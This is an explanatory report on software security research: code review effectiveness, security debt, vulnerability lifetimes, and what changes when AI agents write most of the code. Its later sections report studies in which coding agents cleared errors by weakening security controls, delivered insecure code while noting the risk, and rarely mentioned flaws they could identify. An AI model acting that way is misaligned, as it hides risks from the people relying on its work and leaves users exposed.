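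One explanation is bystander apathy, where each reviewer assumes that somebody else is reading carefully. But the result need not mean that extra reviewers do harm. Suppose 100 files in a browser handle data from hostile websites, and 20 of them would end up vulnerable after an ordinary review. The team assigns extra reviewers to these files, who prevent five of the 20 vulnerabilities. Another 1,000 files do less risky work and get one reviewer each, and 20 of them end up vulnerable. A researcher who compared the groups would find that 15% of the heavily reviewed files were vulnerable and only 2% of the others, even though the extra reviewers had helped. Allowing for file size does not remove this problem, because a short file can be dangerous. Files that developers change often also accumulate both more reviewers and more chances for a mistake.

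Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016), in *A security perspective on code review*, also studied Chromium but reached the opposite conclusion, suggesting that adding reviewers helps. They examined 71 security flaws that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed. (The abstract swaps these two numbers.) More than two reviewers had taken part in 55% of the catches, but the study did not check how many took part in the reviews that missed a flaw. If half of all Chromium reviews had more than two reviewers, the 55% would be very weak evidence that adding reviewers helps.

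Thompson found no link between the number of people commenting and a project's security issues, but Thompson compared whole projects, while Meneely compared files. The evidence doesn't settle whether adding a second or third reviewer catches more vulnerabilities.

### Expertise

The same Chromium data showed a clearer result for reviewers' expertise than for their number. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes. The problem with the headcount strengthens this result, because sending security experts to the riskiest files should make expertise look harmful in the data.

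Mozilla is a second such case. Changes to its core infrastructure need a "super review" from one of about 30 very experienced developers, on top of the ordinary review. Across Mozilla as a whole, reviewers missed fewer bugs in these changes than in others of similar size, even though one would expect core changes to go wrong most often.

General experience may not be enough to catch vulnerabilities. Di Biase and colleagues describe an experiment in which Edmundson and others hired 30 developers to review a web application. Nobody found all of its security flaws, and the more experienced developers did no better. The sample was small, and a one-off review of unfamiliar code is quite different from daily work on one's own project. Still, the result is consistent with the Chromium finding, where the useful experience was with security fixes.

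Security rarely comes up in ordinary code review. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen Chromium review comments from 2014 and found that 11 concerned a security flaw. Most changes have no bearing on security, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were careless. But reviewers who see a security flaw in about one of every hundred comments get little practice at spotting them.

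### What makes reviewers miss a flaw

Most of the studies above can't distinguish failed review from code that was bad to begin with. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, addressed this with a case-control study, a design from medicine that compares people who already have a disease with people who don't and looks back for differences. Paul and colleagues started with 404,878 reviews in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops, and found 516 in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. Every change in the comparison contained a security defect, so differences between the two groups should reflect how well people reviewed the code.

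The strongest predictor of a missed vulnerability was the number of directories the change touched. Each additional directory lowered the odds of a catch by about a quarter. Lines changed and files changed correlated so strongly with the number of directories that the researchers kept only the directory count, so it also stands in for the overall size of the change. Reviewers also missed more in files that developers had already changed many times. They caught more when the review took longer, when the reviewer had done much of the earlier review of that file, and when the reviewer and the author had often worked together. The odds of a catch were four and a half times higher if the change was a bug fix, perhaps because people expect problems in code that has just broken.

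Adding reviewers made no difference. Surprisingly, people who had done more reviews in the past caught less, though Kononenko and colleagues found the reverse at Mozilla.

| Factor | Paul and colleagues: security flaws, Chromium OS | Kononenko and colleagues: all bugs, Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Larger or more widely spread change | more misses | more misses |
| Reviewer has done more reviews before | more misses | fewer misses |
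| Reviewer has more requests waiting | no data | more misses |
| Review takes longer | fewer misses | no data |
| More people involved | no difference (reviewers) | fewer misses (people commenting) |

The two studies may agree more than they seem to. The number of reviews someone has done reflects both skill and workload, because projects give the most work to their most trusted reviewers. Kononenko and colleagues measured the queue of waiting requests separately, so their count of past reviews mostly reflects skill. Paul and colleagues did not measure the queue, so their count may mostly reflect workload. They suggest that review fatigue or rushed reading could explain their result, but also that spotting vulnerabilities could be a skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach. If workload is the right explanation, both studies show that overloaded reviewers miss more, but Paul and colleagues'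 data can't confirm that explanation.

*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (Bosu, Carver and colleagues, 2014) also found that changes with more lines were more likely to be vulnerable. It examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and found 413 in which reviewers had caught a vulnerability, or about one in 650. Less experienced contributors' changes were 1.8 to 24 times as likely to be vulnerable as those of experienced contributors, although experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes because they wrote most of the code. The study counted only vulnerabilities that reviewers noticed, so its rates reflect both how often changes were vulnerable and how often reviewers caught the problem. Newcomers' higher rate may partly come from reviewers reading their work more carefully.

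A thousand-line change will naturally contain more flaws than a ten-line one, and splitting it into a hundred pieces does not remove any of them, so Bosu's result alone gives no reason to split large changes. Paul's result does, because it concerns how often reviewers catch a flaw that is already there. But a change that touches ten directories is often different work from one that touches a single directory, and it may stay hard to review even when split.

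Whether reviewers catch a flaw also depends on its type. In data from Paul and colleagues, reviewers caught all 53 uses of functions known to be unsafe and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly and 8 of 66 failures of access control, the rules about who may do what. Paul and colleagues explain that a reviewer can see an unsafe function in a line or two, but can judge an access rule only by knowing how the rest of the program works or by running it.

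Those ratios are not true catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups differently. They found the catches by searching review comments for 105 words and the misses by searching a database of security bugs. The search words include the names of several unsafe functions but not "validate" or "sanitize", so the search favoured some types of flaw over others. The access control result is harder to dismiss, because the list did include "permission", "privilege" and "authenticate". That result matters for agentic products, whose permission checks are a form of access control.

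In the Chromium browser, di Biase and colleagues found that memory errors that are easy to make in C++ accounted for 29% of the flaws reviewers missed and 11% of those they caught. Such errors are often visible in a few lines, which doesn't fit Paul's explanation well. Reviewers did better on attacks specific to browsers, such as hostile scripts hidden in web pages, perhaps because they had learned to worry about them.

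### Reviewing code that an agent wrote

People wrote almost all of the code in these studies, since the latest reviews date from March 2019. Some of the findings probably carry over to pull requests from coding agents. An agent can produce wide changes quickly, and a person who receives many of them will have a longer review queue. In these studies, wide changes and longer queues were both associated with more missed vulnerabilities.

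Other findings may not carry over to code written by agents. Reviewers did better when they knew the author from earlier reviews and could guess where that person tended to make mistakes. Someone who reviews the same agent every day may learn its habits, but those habits can change whenever the vendor updates the model. The bug-fix result may also weaken if agents send so many fixes that reviewers are no longer suspicious of them.

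AI agents also make it less clear what counts as a review. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result, the project's records may show separate parties writing and approving the code. McIntosh and colleagues did not count self-approval as review, because an author who submits a change already believes it is ready. A developer who has described a task, watched the agent work and wants the result is in a rather similar position. A team's records could therefore show full review coverage even though nobody without a stake in the changes had read them. However, the developer did not write the code, and may read it more critically than an author would.

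Review time is also a misleading measure of how well reviews catch flaws. The Faros data from the previous section showed review taking 91% longer among developers who used AI. Longer reviews caught more flaws in Paul's study, but a review also takes longer when the request sits unread in a queue, and at Mozilla reviewers missed more when queues were long.

### What a team risks by cutting review time

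The same ambiguity affects any advice about shortening reviews. Paul and colleagues measured the time from the start of a review until the author merged or abandoned the change, and McIntosh and colleagues measured the time from upload to approval. Neither group could measure how long anyone spent reading. A change that waited two days and got five minutes of attention would count as a slow, careful review. A team that halves the waiting time without reducing the reading time may therefore do no harm. McIntosh's rule of 200 lines an hour identifies only approvals too fast for anyone to have read the code properly, and even these were associated with more defects in only one of three releases.

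The risk of cutting the code reading itself depends on what share of vulnerabilities reviewers catch now. Dropping review would double the number that reach users if reviewers catch half of all vulnerabilities, and add about 11% if they catch one in ten. The studies do not give this share. The 71 catches and 114 misses in Chromium cannot be combined into a 38% catch rate, because the catches came from a keyword search of 2014 comments and the misses from vulnerabilities published in 2015.

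The evidence is better on where teams can save review time. It most strongly supports keeping changes narrow, so that each takes less time to read, and spreading reviews among more people when a few have long queues. It also suggests that a few minutes from someone who has worked on security fixes may be more useful than a third approval from someone who has not. Changes to access rules and input checks are poor candidates for a quick review. Automated tools, which later sections discuss, can take over checking for some of the simple flaws that reviewers catch easily.

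These are all correlations, because teams chose which changes to read closely and none of the researchers assigned the depth of review at random. Light review will look safer than it is if teams read the risky changes most closely, as in the Chromium example, and more dangerous than it is if they skimp on code they have neglected in other ways, as may have happened in Qt. Nobody can tell from the records which bias is larger.

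Thompson describes the experiment that would settle the question, in which researchers recruit projects that do not review their code and make a random half of them start, but notes that it might cost too much. A large company could more simply give a random half of its changes a second reviewer. Vulnerabilities are so rare that, at Bosu's rate of one caught per 650 changes, the company would need roughly 50,000 changes in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase in catches. Planting flaws for reviewers to find would require far fewer changes, but reviewers who know they may be tested will probably read more carefully than usual.

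## Does security debt lead to more vulnerabilities?

A flaw that reviewers miss reaches users and stays in the product until somebody finds it and the team fixes it. The main industry survey defines security debt as flaws that a team knows about and has left unfixed for more than a year. This definition excludes flaws that nobody has found, but they expose users just as much.

Security debt increases the number of open vulnerabilities by definition, because a known flaw stays open for as long as the team delays fixing it. It is less clear whether debt also leads developers to write new flaws, and the evidence is indirect. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* traced 3,663 vulnerabilities and found that developers with a high workload had contributed most of them, often during maintenance. A long repair backlog adds to developers' workload, but so does a full schedule of new features.

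### How much debt companies carry

The figures come from Veracode, which sells tools for scanning and repairing code. Its *2026 State of Software Security* (2026) draws on scans of 1.6 million applications and defines critical debt as old flaws that are severe and highly exploitable. Veracode (2024) also counted flaws as debt after one year, so the two reports' shares are roughly comparable. The half-life is the time teams took to fix half of the flaws.

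| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with security debt | 71% | 74% | 82% |
| Organizations with critical debt | 46% | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 42% | 49% |
| Half-life of a flaw | no data | 252 days | 243 days |

The share of organizations with security debt probably overstates the problem, because one old flaw in one application seems to be enough for an organization to count. If 49% of applications have debt, a company with five unrelated applications would have a more than 95% chance of counting. The rise in the share of applications with debt, from 42% to 49%, is better evidence that debt has grown.

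In Veracode (2026), the company's security evangelist, Chris Wysopal, says the speed of software development creates flaws faster than teams can fix them. But the survey did not measure how often customers release or how much code they write, and the share of applications with any flaw fell from 80% to 78%. Cyentia's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), from the firm that analyzed the data, offers a narrower explanation, that detection improves a little each year while the capacity to fix flaws hardly changes. A better scanner finds more existing flaws, so a company's debt can grow without its software getting any worse. About four-fifths of the findings come from static analysis tools, which read code without running it and flag some problems that no attacker could use.

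Repair times are more informative. Teams fixed half of their flaws within 243 days. If they had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 243 days, about 35% would still have been open after a year, 12% after two years and under 1% after five. Veracode found that 42%, 28% and 10% were still open. Teams seem to fix a flaw fairly soon or leave it for years, so modestly shortening the time they take to fix the first half would do little to reduce the number of old flaws. Security MEA's *Half Of Organizations Struggle With Critical Security Debt* reports that the fix time Veracode measured rose from 171 to 252 days in the five years to 2025.

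Third-party components contain only 9% of all the old flaws but 66% of the critical ones, and it takes 358 days to fix half of the flaws in them. A team can often update a library it uses directly, but if the flaw is in another library that this one depends on, updating the other library may break the one the team uses.

### How long flaws live

Veracode starts counting when a scan reports a flaw. Measuring a flaw's whole lifetime requires knowing when a developer introduced it, which security advisories rarely record. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated that date from the change history behind each fix. They checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins had already been traced. The average of their estimates was 117 days off the true average lifetime of 1,248 days. Single estimates were often wrong by years,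 so the method is reliable only for averages.

They then applied it to 11 large open-source projects. The average vulnerability lasted 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was about three years.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | browser | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux | operating system kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
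| OpenSSL | encryption library | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| tcpdump | network analysis tool | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a five-year-old flaw was about as likely to be fixed in the next month as a one-year-old flaw. This is hard to reconcile with the honeymoon effect, which predicts that few flaws are found early on, although the estimates are too coarse to rule out a honeymoon of a few weeks. Within a project, the type of flaw made no significant difference to how long it lasted. In Chromium, flaws in permissions, authentication and encryption lasted 736 days on average, and memory errors lasted 770. Reviewers at Chromium OS missed most access control flaws, but there is no sign in these figures that such flaws are harder to find after release.

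The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought the code was aging while developers introduced flaws about as fast as they fixed them. They considered this more likely than developers introducing fewer flaws and working through the old ones, because the distribution of ages kept its exponential shape. Encouragingly, vulnerable code was younger than the code around it, and in Chromium the gap was widening, which suggests that some old parts of the program had few flaws left to find.

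These data end in 2020. The researchers had expected fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs, to find very old flaws first and then shorten flaws' lifetimes. They saw neither effect in Linux, where fuzzers were still finding flaws more than 13 years old in already fuzzed parts of the kernel. AI models may now be having the first effect. Mozilla fixed very old flaws in 2026, which raised the average lifetime of its fixed flaws but left fewer flaws open, so a rising average is not necessarily bad news.

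### Does code get safer if developers leave it alone?

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied whether software becomes more or less secure with age. They examined 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, from 1998 to 2005. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that period, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. That version also supplied 61% of the lines of code in the last version, so the old code had about its proportional share of the vulnerabilities.

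Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By one statistical estimate, people had found about two-thirds of these flaws. Improvement was slow, though, because finding half of the flaws took at least 2.6 years.

New code had no fewer known flaws per line than the original code. People found 59 flaws in the 10.1 million original lines within four years, or 5.8 per million. In the seven releases that followed, they found 36 flaws in 5.8 million new or altered lines within four years of each release, or 6.2 per million. The true rate for new code was probably higher, because the line count included files that developers had only renamed and slightly edited. Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the size of a release and its number of flaws, but with only eight releases to compare, they could have detected only a very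 strong link.

Ozment and Schechter had no measure of search effort, so the fall in reports may partly reflect less searching. Eric Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, found no clear fall in three of four operating systems, although the dates in its database were unreliable. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found no evidence that Mozilla and two Apache web servers were running out of vulnerabilities to fix. However, they counted fixes across whole products, and developers were constantly adding code, so new flaws may have hidden a decline in old ones.

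A longer study of OpenBSD supports the original result. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, followed OpenBSD to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. In both, the number of vulnerabilities per line fell over time, while the rate in newly added code rose and fell without clearly improving. The most recent versions look better than they are because people have had less time to find their flaws.

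Shi and colleagues put the median lifetime of a Firefox flaw at 308 days, while Alexopoulos and colleagues put it at 1,082. Much of the gap probably comes from how they dated the flaws. Shi and colleagues dated each flaw from the newest line the fix changed, and treated everything older than Firefox 4 as if it dated from March 2011. Both choices shorten the measured lifetimes. Anyone who quotes a lifetime for an agentic product should say how they dated the flaws, since the method can change the answer by a factor of three.

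OpenBSD's old code improved because people kept finding and fixing its flaws, not because of age alone. Developers also copied some of the old files unchanged into other parts of the system, along with any flaws they contained. Mozilla's extended-support line of Firefox benefited from the same kind of work, but most of its disclosed flaws were still in old code.

### Predicting which files are vulnerable

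Security staff who can read only part of a program want to know which part is most likely to contain flaws. In 2011, Shin, Meneely and colleagues, in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tested 28 measures on Firefox and the Linux kernel in Red Hat's commercial version. The measures described how complicated a file was, how often and how heavily developers had changed it (churn), and how the developers who worked on it were connected to one another. The researchers counted a file as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release. In both projects, 24 of the 28 measures differed significantly between vulnerable files and the rest.

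Models that combined the three kinds of measure flagged over 80% of the vulnerable files (their recall) and just under 25% of the other files. Fewer than 1.4% of files were vulnerable, so the models' precision, the share of flagged files that are vulnerable, was low. In a program with 10,000 files, 140 of them vulnerable, a model at those limits would flag 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 others, a precision of about 4%.

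A reader would have to go through roughly 23 flagged files to find one with a known flaw, which is still about three times better than picking files at random. Compared with random selection, the models cut the number of files to inspect by over 71%. They cut the number of lines, a closer measure of reading effort, by only a little over 28%, because the flagged files were longer than average. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since a file counted as clean if nobody had found a flaw in it yet. Despite these results, open-source projects have made little use of such measures, according to *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing* (2025).

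Shin and colleagues expected churn to matter because each change risks a new mistake, and the OpenBSD figures are consistent with that. But churn would predict vulnerabilities even if changes were harmless. In Firefox, the JavaScript engine, which runs code supplied by any website the user visits, had the most vulnerabilities. Developers have many reasons to keep changing such a component, and attackers have many reasons to study it. Long files also collect more edits and more flaws because they are long. A flaw can also cause churn, because developers usually fix vulnerabilities by adding code that checks the program's inputs.

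Code changes can also remove flaws. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a memory error that entered Linux in 2015. About a year later, a developer removed it while tidying the code, with no sign that anyone recognized it as a security problem. Six months after that, a change that added new functionality reintroduced the error, and developers fixed it within a month. Freezing the file would have either preserved the flaw or prevented its return, depending on when the freeze began.

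A team can therefore reasonably use churn to decide where to send its best reviewers, but churn poorly predicts what would happen if the team stopped changing the code. That depends on how many flaws the changes introduce and how many they remove, and a model that ranks files does not separate the two.

### Why a company may sell first and fix later

Companies sometimes take on security debt deliberately. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software company that can release a product early with more bugs or later with fewer, and can invest in repairs after release. Once the company has written a patch, sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing.

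Suppose that releasing six months early means fixing 30 more flaws after launch, at $20,000 each. The total is $600,000 however many people use the product, which is $600 per user for a thousand users and 60 cents per user for a million. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model, by contrast, has to pay to repair every car. A software company that expects a large market therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once the market has grown.

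In the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. One explanation is that customers keep part of the benefit of getting a useful product sooner, so the company gives that benefit too little weight. In a 2003 version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a competitor. The company with the more valuable product then released earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but customers gained from using the product sooner and from the company spending more on patches.

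Early release serves users in this way only if the company later makes the repairs, and its incentive to do so depends on the size of the market. The maker of a popular browser can spread the cost of a patch over hundreds of millions of people, but a company with an in-house application for 50 users can't. This may be one reason a tenth of the flaws in Veracode's data are still open after five years.

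The argument also works better for ordinary bugs than for vulnerabilities. If a drawing program crashes, a patch ends the harm, and users may well prefer a program that sometimes crashes to none. But a patch can't undo the theft of a company's customer records through a security flaw, and the customers harmed never chose the software. The seller has little reason to consider their losses unless it faces legal liability or damage to its reputation. An early release is most likely to be good for users when it gives them something they need soon, attackers can't do much damage before the patch, and the people at risk are the ones who benefit.

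Releasing early can also help a company find its bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) studies release decisions by companies that rely on customers to report defects. Customers notice crashes, but they rarely notice that a permission check is too loose, and an attacker who notices has no reason to report it.

Finally, some users never install the patch. August, Dao and Kim (2018) argue in *Market Segmentation and Software Security* that patching has worked less well than hoped because users who can choose whether to update have too little incentive to do so. They suggest that companies charge customers who want to control their updates and update everyone else automatically.

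## What changes when AI writes most of the code?

The studies of code review and security debt cover code that people wrote. At the companies that make the best-known agentic products, AI now writes most of the new code, including much of the code in those products.

### How much AI writes, and who checks it

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The 80% figure includes only lines merged into production that the company could trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders estimate 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experiments. The share depends on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an earlier claim of 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the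 company-wide average nearer 50%, with only a minority of teams at 90%.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approve the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that individual engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic said in January that AI wrote all of their code. One of them was Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who had not written any code for more than two months.

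AI writes a smaller share of the code at other companies. Developers at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in early 2026, according to DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams. A survey by Sonar, another vendor, put the share at 42% for 2025, but it also counted code that AI had only "significantly assisted".

These shares describe who typed the code, and a person may still have directed the work or read the result. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it merges. It estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck. This is plausible, because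 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that counting lines exaggerates the productivity gain, but more lines still means more code to review. If each engineer spends as many hours on review as before, each line gets about an eighth of the review time.

### Projects before and after they adopted an agent

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful study of speed and quality together. It covers 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. The adoption date is when a Cursor configuration file first appeared in the project. The study compares these projects with 1,380 that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the preceding months. It uses difference-in-differences,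 which subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same period, so that a general rise or fall in open-source activity does not count as an effect of Cursor.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6%, could be chance |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Duplicated lines | +7.0%, could be chance |
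| Warnings from a static analysis tool | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |

The gain in speed was large but temporary. In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines and made 55% more commits. The increase in commits fell to 14.5% in the second month, and after that neither measure was significantly higher than it would have been without Cursor. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted through the six months after adoption that the researchers charted.

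The warnings cover possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain, and some are false alarms, so a 30% rise in warnings does not mean a 30% rise in vulnerabilities. In a second analysis that adjusted for project size, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though code was still about 9% more complex. Cursor users seem to have produced more code with about the usual number of warnings per line. If vulnerabilities followed the same pattern, AI would increase the number of escapes by increasing the pace of change, while flaws per change would stay about the same.

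He and colleagues offer two explanations for why the speed gain faded. The first is that the messier code slowed developers down. Their model's coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the following month by about 39%. (The paper's text gives 64.5%, which seems to be an arithmetic slip.) But complexity rose by only 42%, and they estimate it would have needed roughly a threefold increase to cancel the gain. The second explanation, which they think likely, is that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and stopped. In the months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, the speed gain persisted, and so did a larger rise in warnings.

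This evidence is already old. Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. Anthropic's output per engineer has climbed for more than a year, so the gains don't always end after two months, though Anthropic builds the tool and is not a typical user.

Newer data from companies suggest that the pressure has moved to code review. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) made the same kind of before-and-after comparison across 718 firms. Agents raised coding productivity, but not all of the gain reached finished software, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, a French news article that appears to describe the same study, reports a 49% increase in review time. The extra requests for changes could mean that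 the code was worse or that reviewers read it more suspiciously. Either way, reviewers were still stopping some of it. This is more consistent with DORA's finding that AI raises both throughput and instability than with a collapse of checking.

### Applications that almost nobody checked

In "vibe coding", a user describes an application in ordinary language, an agent builds it, and often no one reads the code. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, searched GitHub for traces of two such tools, Claude Code and the application builder Lovable. They kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. They audited a random 200 of the live ones.

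Two AI agents, each run with two different sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidates, and a further AI check cut these to 1,287. Two researchers examined each one and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. The 200 applications averaged about six vulnerabilities each, and 182 (91%) had at least one. The researchers rated two-thirds of the flaws high or critical. Broken access control was the largest category, accounting for 29% of the flaws and affecting 64% of the applications.

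There is no comparable figure for human-written applications to set against the 91%. The typical application had about 8,000 lines and went from first commit to last in about eight days, and an amateur writing one by hand in a hurry might do as badly. The study shows what agents produce when nobody supplies security knowledge. This matters to the people whose data these sites hold, but it is weak evidence about a company with reviewers and tests.

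The causes Deng and colleagues identified are more useful for judging professional teams. More than half of the flaws (55.5%) arose because the agent left out a protection that nobody had asked for, such as checking a user's input before using it. A good reviewer or a standing set of instructions might supply the missing protection. Two smaller causes could easily turn up in a mature project. In 9.3% of cases, the agent applied a protection in one part of the program but missed other places that needed it. In another 8.4%, it cleared a visible error by weakening a security control, and because the feature then worked, the user had no reason to look again.

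Deng and colleagues reran 70 of the cases to see whether better models or better requests would help. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked for the same feature, and checked whether the flaw came back. They ran each case three times per set-up, using three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

| Model | Request | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|---|
| Luna (weakest) | short | 39.5% |
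| Terra (middle) | short | 25.7% |
| Sol (strongest) | short | 26.2% |
| Terra | short, plus "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra | detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The strongest model did no better than the middle one. Professional-sounding instructions made things worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less judgement. The researchers picked cases that had gone wrong once, so some would have gone right on a second try with any model. The fall in the flaw rate from 100% in the original projects to about 26% therefore does not show that the newer models are safer. Chance plays a large part. In 22% of the combinations of case and set-up, the three identical runs did not all have the same outcome. In 90 of the 434 runs that reproduced a flaw, the agent explicitly noted the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

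### Agents copy the flaws around them

The older research left it unclear whether security debt leads people to write new flaws, but there is now direct evidence that it leads agents to do so. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the existing code.

In the first experiment, agents running on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol built the server side of web applications in 96 tasks. They worked in a folder that already held up to five other finished applications, which the new one did not depend on. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each existing application, and tested the agents' work by attacking it. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both working and secure by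 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. With 288 runs per model in each condition, differences this small could partly be chance, although the results for all three models changed in the expected direction in both comparisons.

The second experiment gave clearer evidence. The researchers took 20 places in five well-known C and C++ projects where developers had once made a memory-safety error, removed the code there, and asked the agent to write the missing code. Similar code elsewhere in the project either contained the necessary check or lacked it. An attempt succeeded if the project built and an input known to trigger the old error no longer did so. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time when the similar code had the check and 42% when it didn't. Across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the difference ranged from 25 to 49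 percentage points and averaged 35.4.

Telling agents to follow the project's style, a very common instruction, widened the gap to 39 to 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security, narrowed it to 11 to 32 points. Insecure neighbouring code had little effect when its kinds of flaw could not occur in the new application, so the agents were copying particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

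When asked to review their own flawed code, three of the models identified the specific vulnerability 70% of the time on average. They rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra gave none. When asked to explain the code, agents said in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed another part of the project with a similar flaw. A model's account of its own choices may be unreliable, but the experiment supports this one, because changing that other code changed the result.

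The gap is probably smaller in an average project. The study used places where a mistake was easy and similar code existed nearby, and it made that similar code either all secure or all insecure, whereas real projects contain a mix of both.

### How copying makes security debt grow

The formula for open vulnerabilities treated the escape rate and the average lifetime as independent. If agents copy flaws from existing code, a longer lifetime can raise the escape rate, because agents can copy a flaw for as long as it stays open.

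Suppose a program has 100 places that need a certain check, 30 of which lack it, and agents add another 100 such places. Assume that an agent's risk of omitting the check rises linearly with the share of existing places that lack it, from 9% when none do to 58% when all do. Those are GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rates, counting a failed build as a flaw. The agents would then add about 23 new flaws. If the team had first fixed the 30 old flaws, without fixing any new ones, the agents would have added about 11.

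Sun and colleagues warn of a cycle that may steadily degrade the security of code as agents write more of it. On these assumptions, however, the share of flawed places settles at around 18%, twice the rate when the surrounding code is clean, because each extra flawed example leads agents to produce only about half of another one. A program that starts above 18% would slowly improve as agents added to it. The level would be higher if a single bad example misled an agent as much as many do, and lower if reviewers caught some of the copies. In any case, the total number of flaws keeps growing with the program.

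If a team's agents write several times as much code as its people used to, they could copy a flaw that stays open for eight months into several times as much new code. About half of flaws stayed open that long in Veracode's latest survey. Fixing old flaws before handing work to an agent is therefore worth more than it was when people wrote the code, at least for the kinds of flaws that new code could repeat.

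### Why benchmark rates are not rates in shipped code

The often-quoted claim that about 40% of AI-written code is vulnerable comes from a 2021 study of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and others. At the time, Copilot suggested completions for code that a developer had begun. Deng and colleagues point out that the study's prompts targeted specific kinds of weakness. The study measured how often Copilot made mistakes on tasks that were prone to them, with no developer reviewing its suggestions.

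The scanning vendor Veracode found in 2025 that AI-generated code passed its security checks 55% of the time. Blake (2026), in *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*, presents this result alongside Pichai's figure that AI writes 75% of Google's code, as if both described the same code. Veracode tested code that models wrote for its test tasks, without any involvement from Google's engineers.

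Benchmarks have improved since then. BaxBench, a 2025 test, runs attacks against finished applications, so a failure means that the application really has a flaw. Sun and colleagues took their web tasks from its successor. Such tests cover only the attacks their designers thought of, so they can miss other flaws. Sun and colleagues report that newer generations of models produce fewer vulnerabilities on these tests, though still a fair number. This is consistent with the GPT-5.6 results, where the strongest model had no advantage over the middle one, because those models belong to the same generation. Models that are better at finding vulnerabilities are not reliably better at avoiding them, and some of the models that copied insecure code are among the strongest available.

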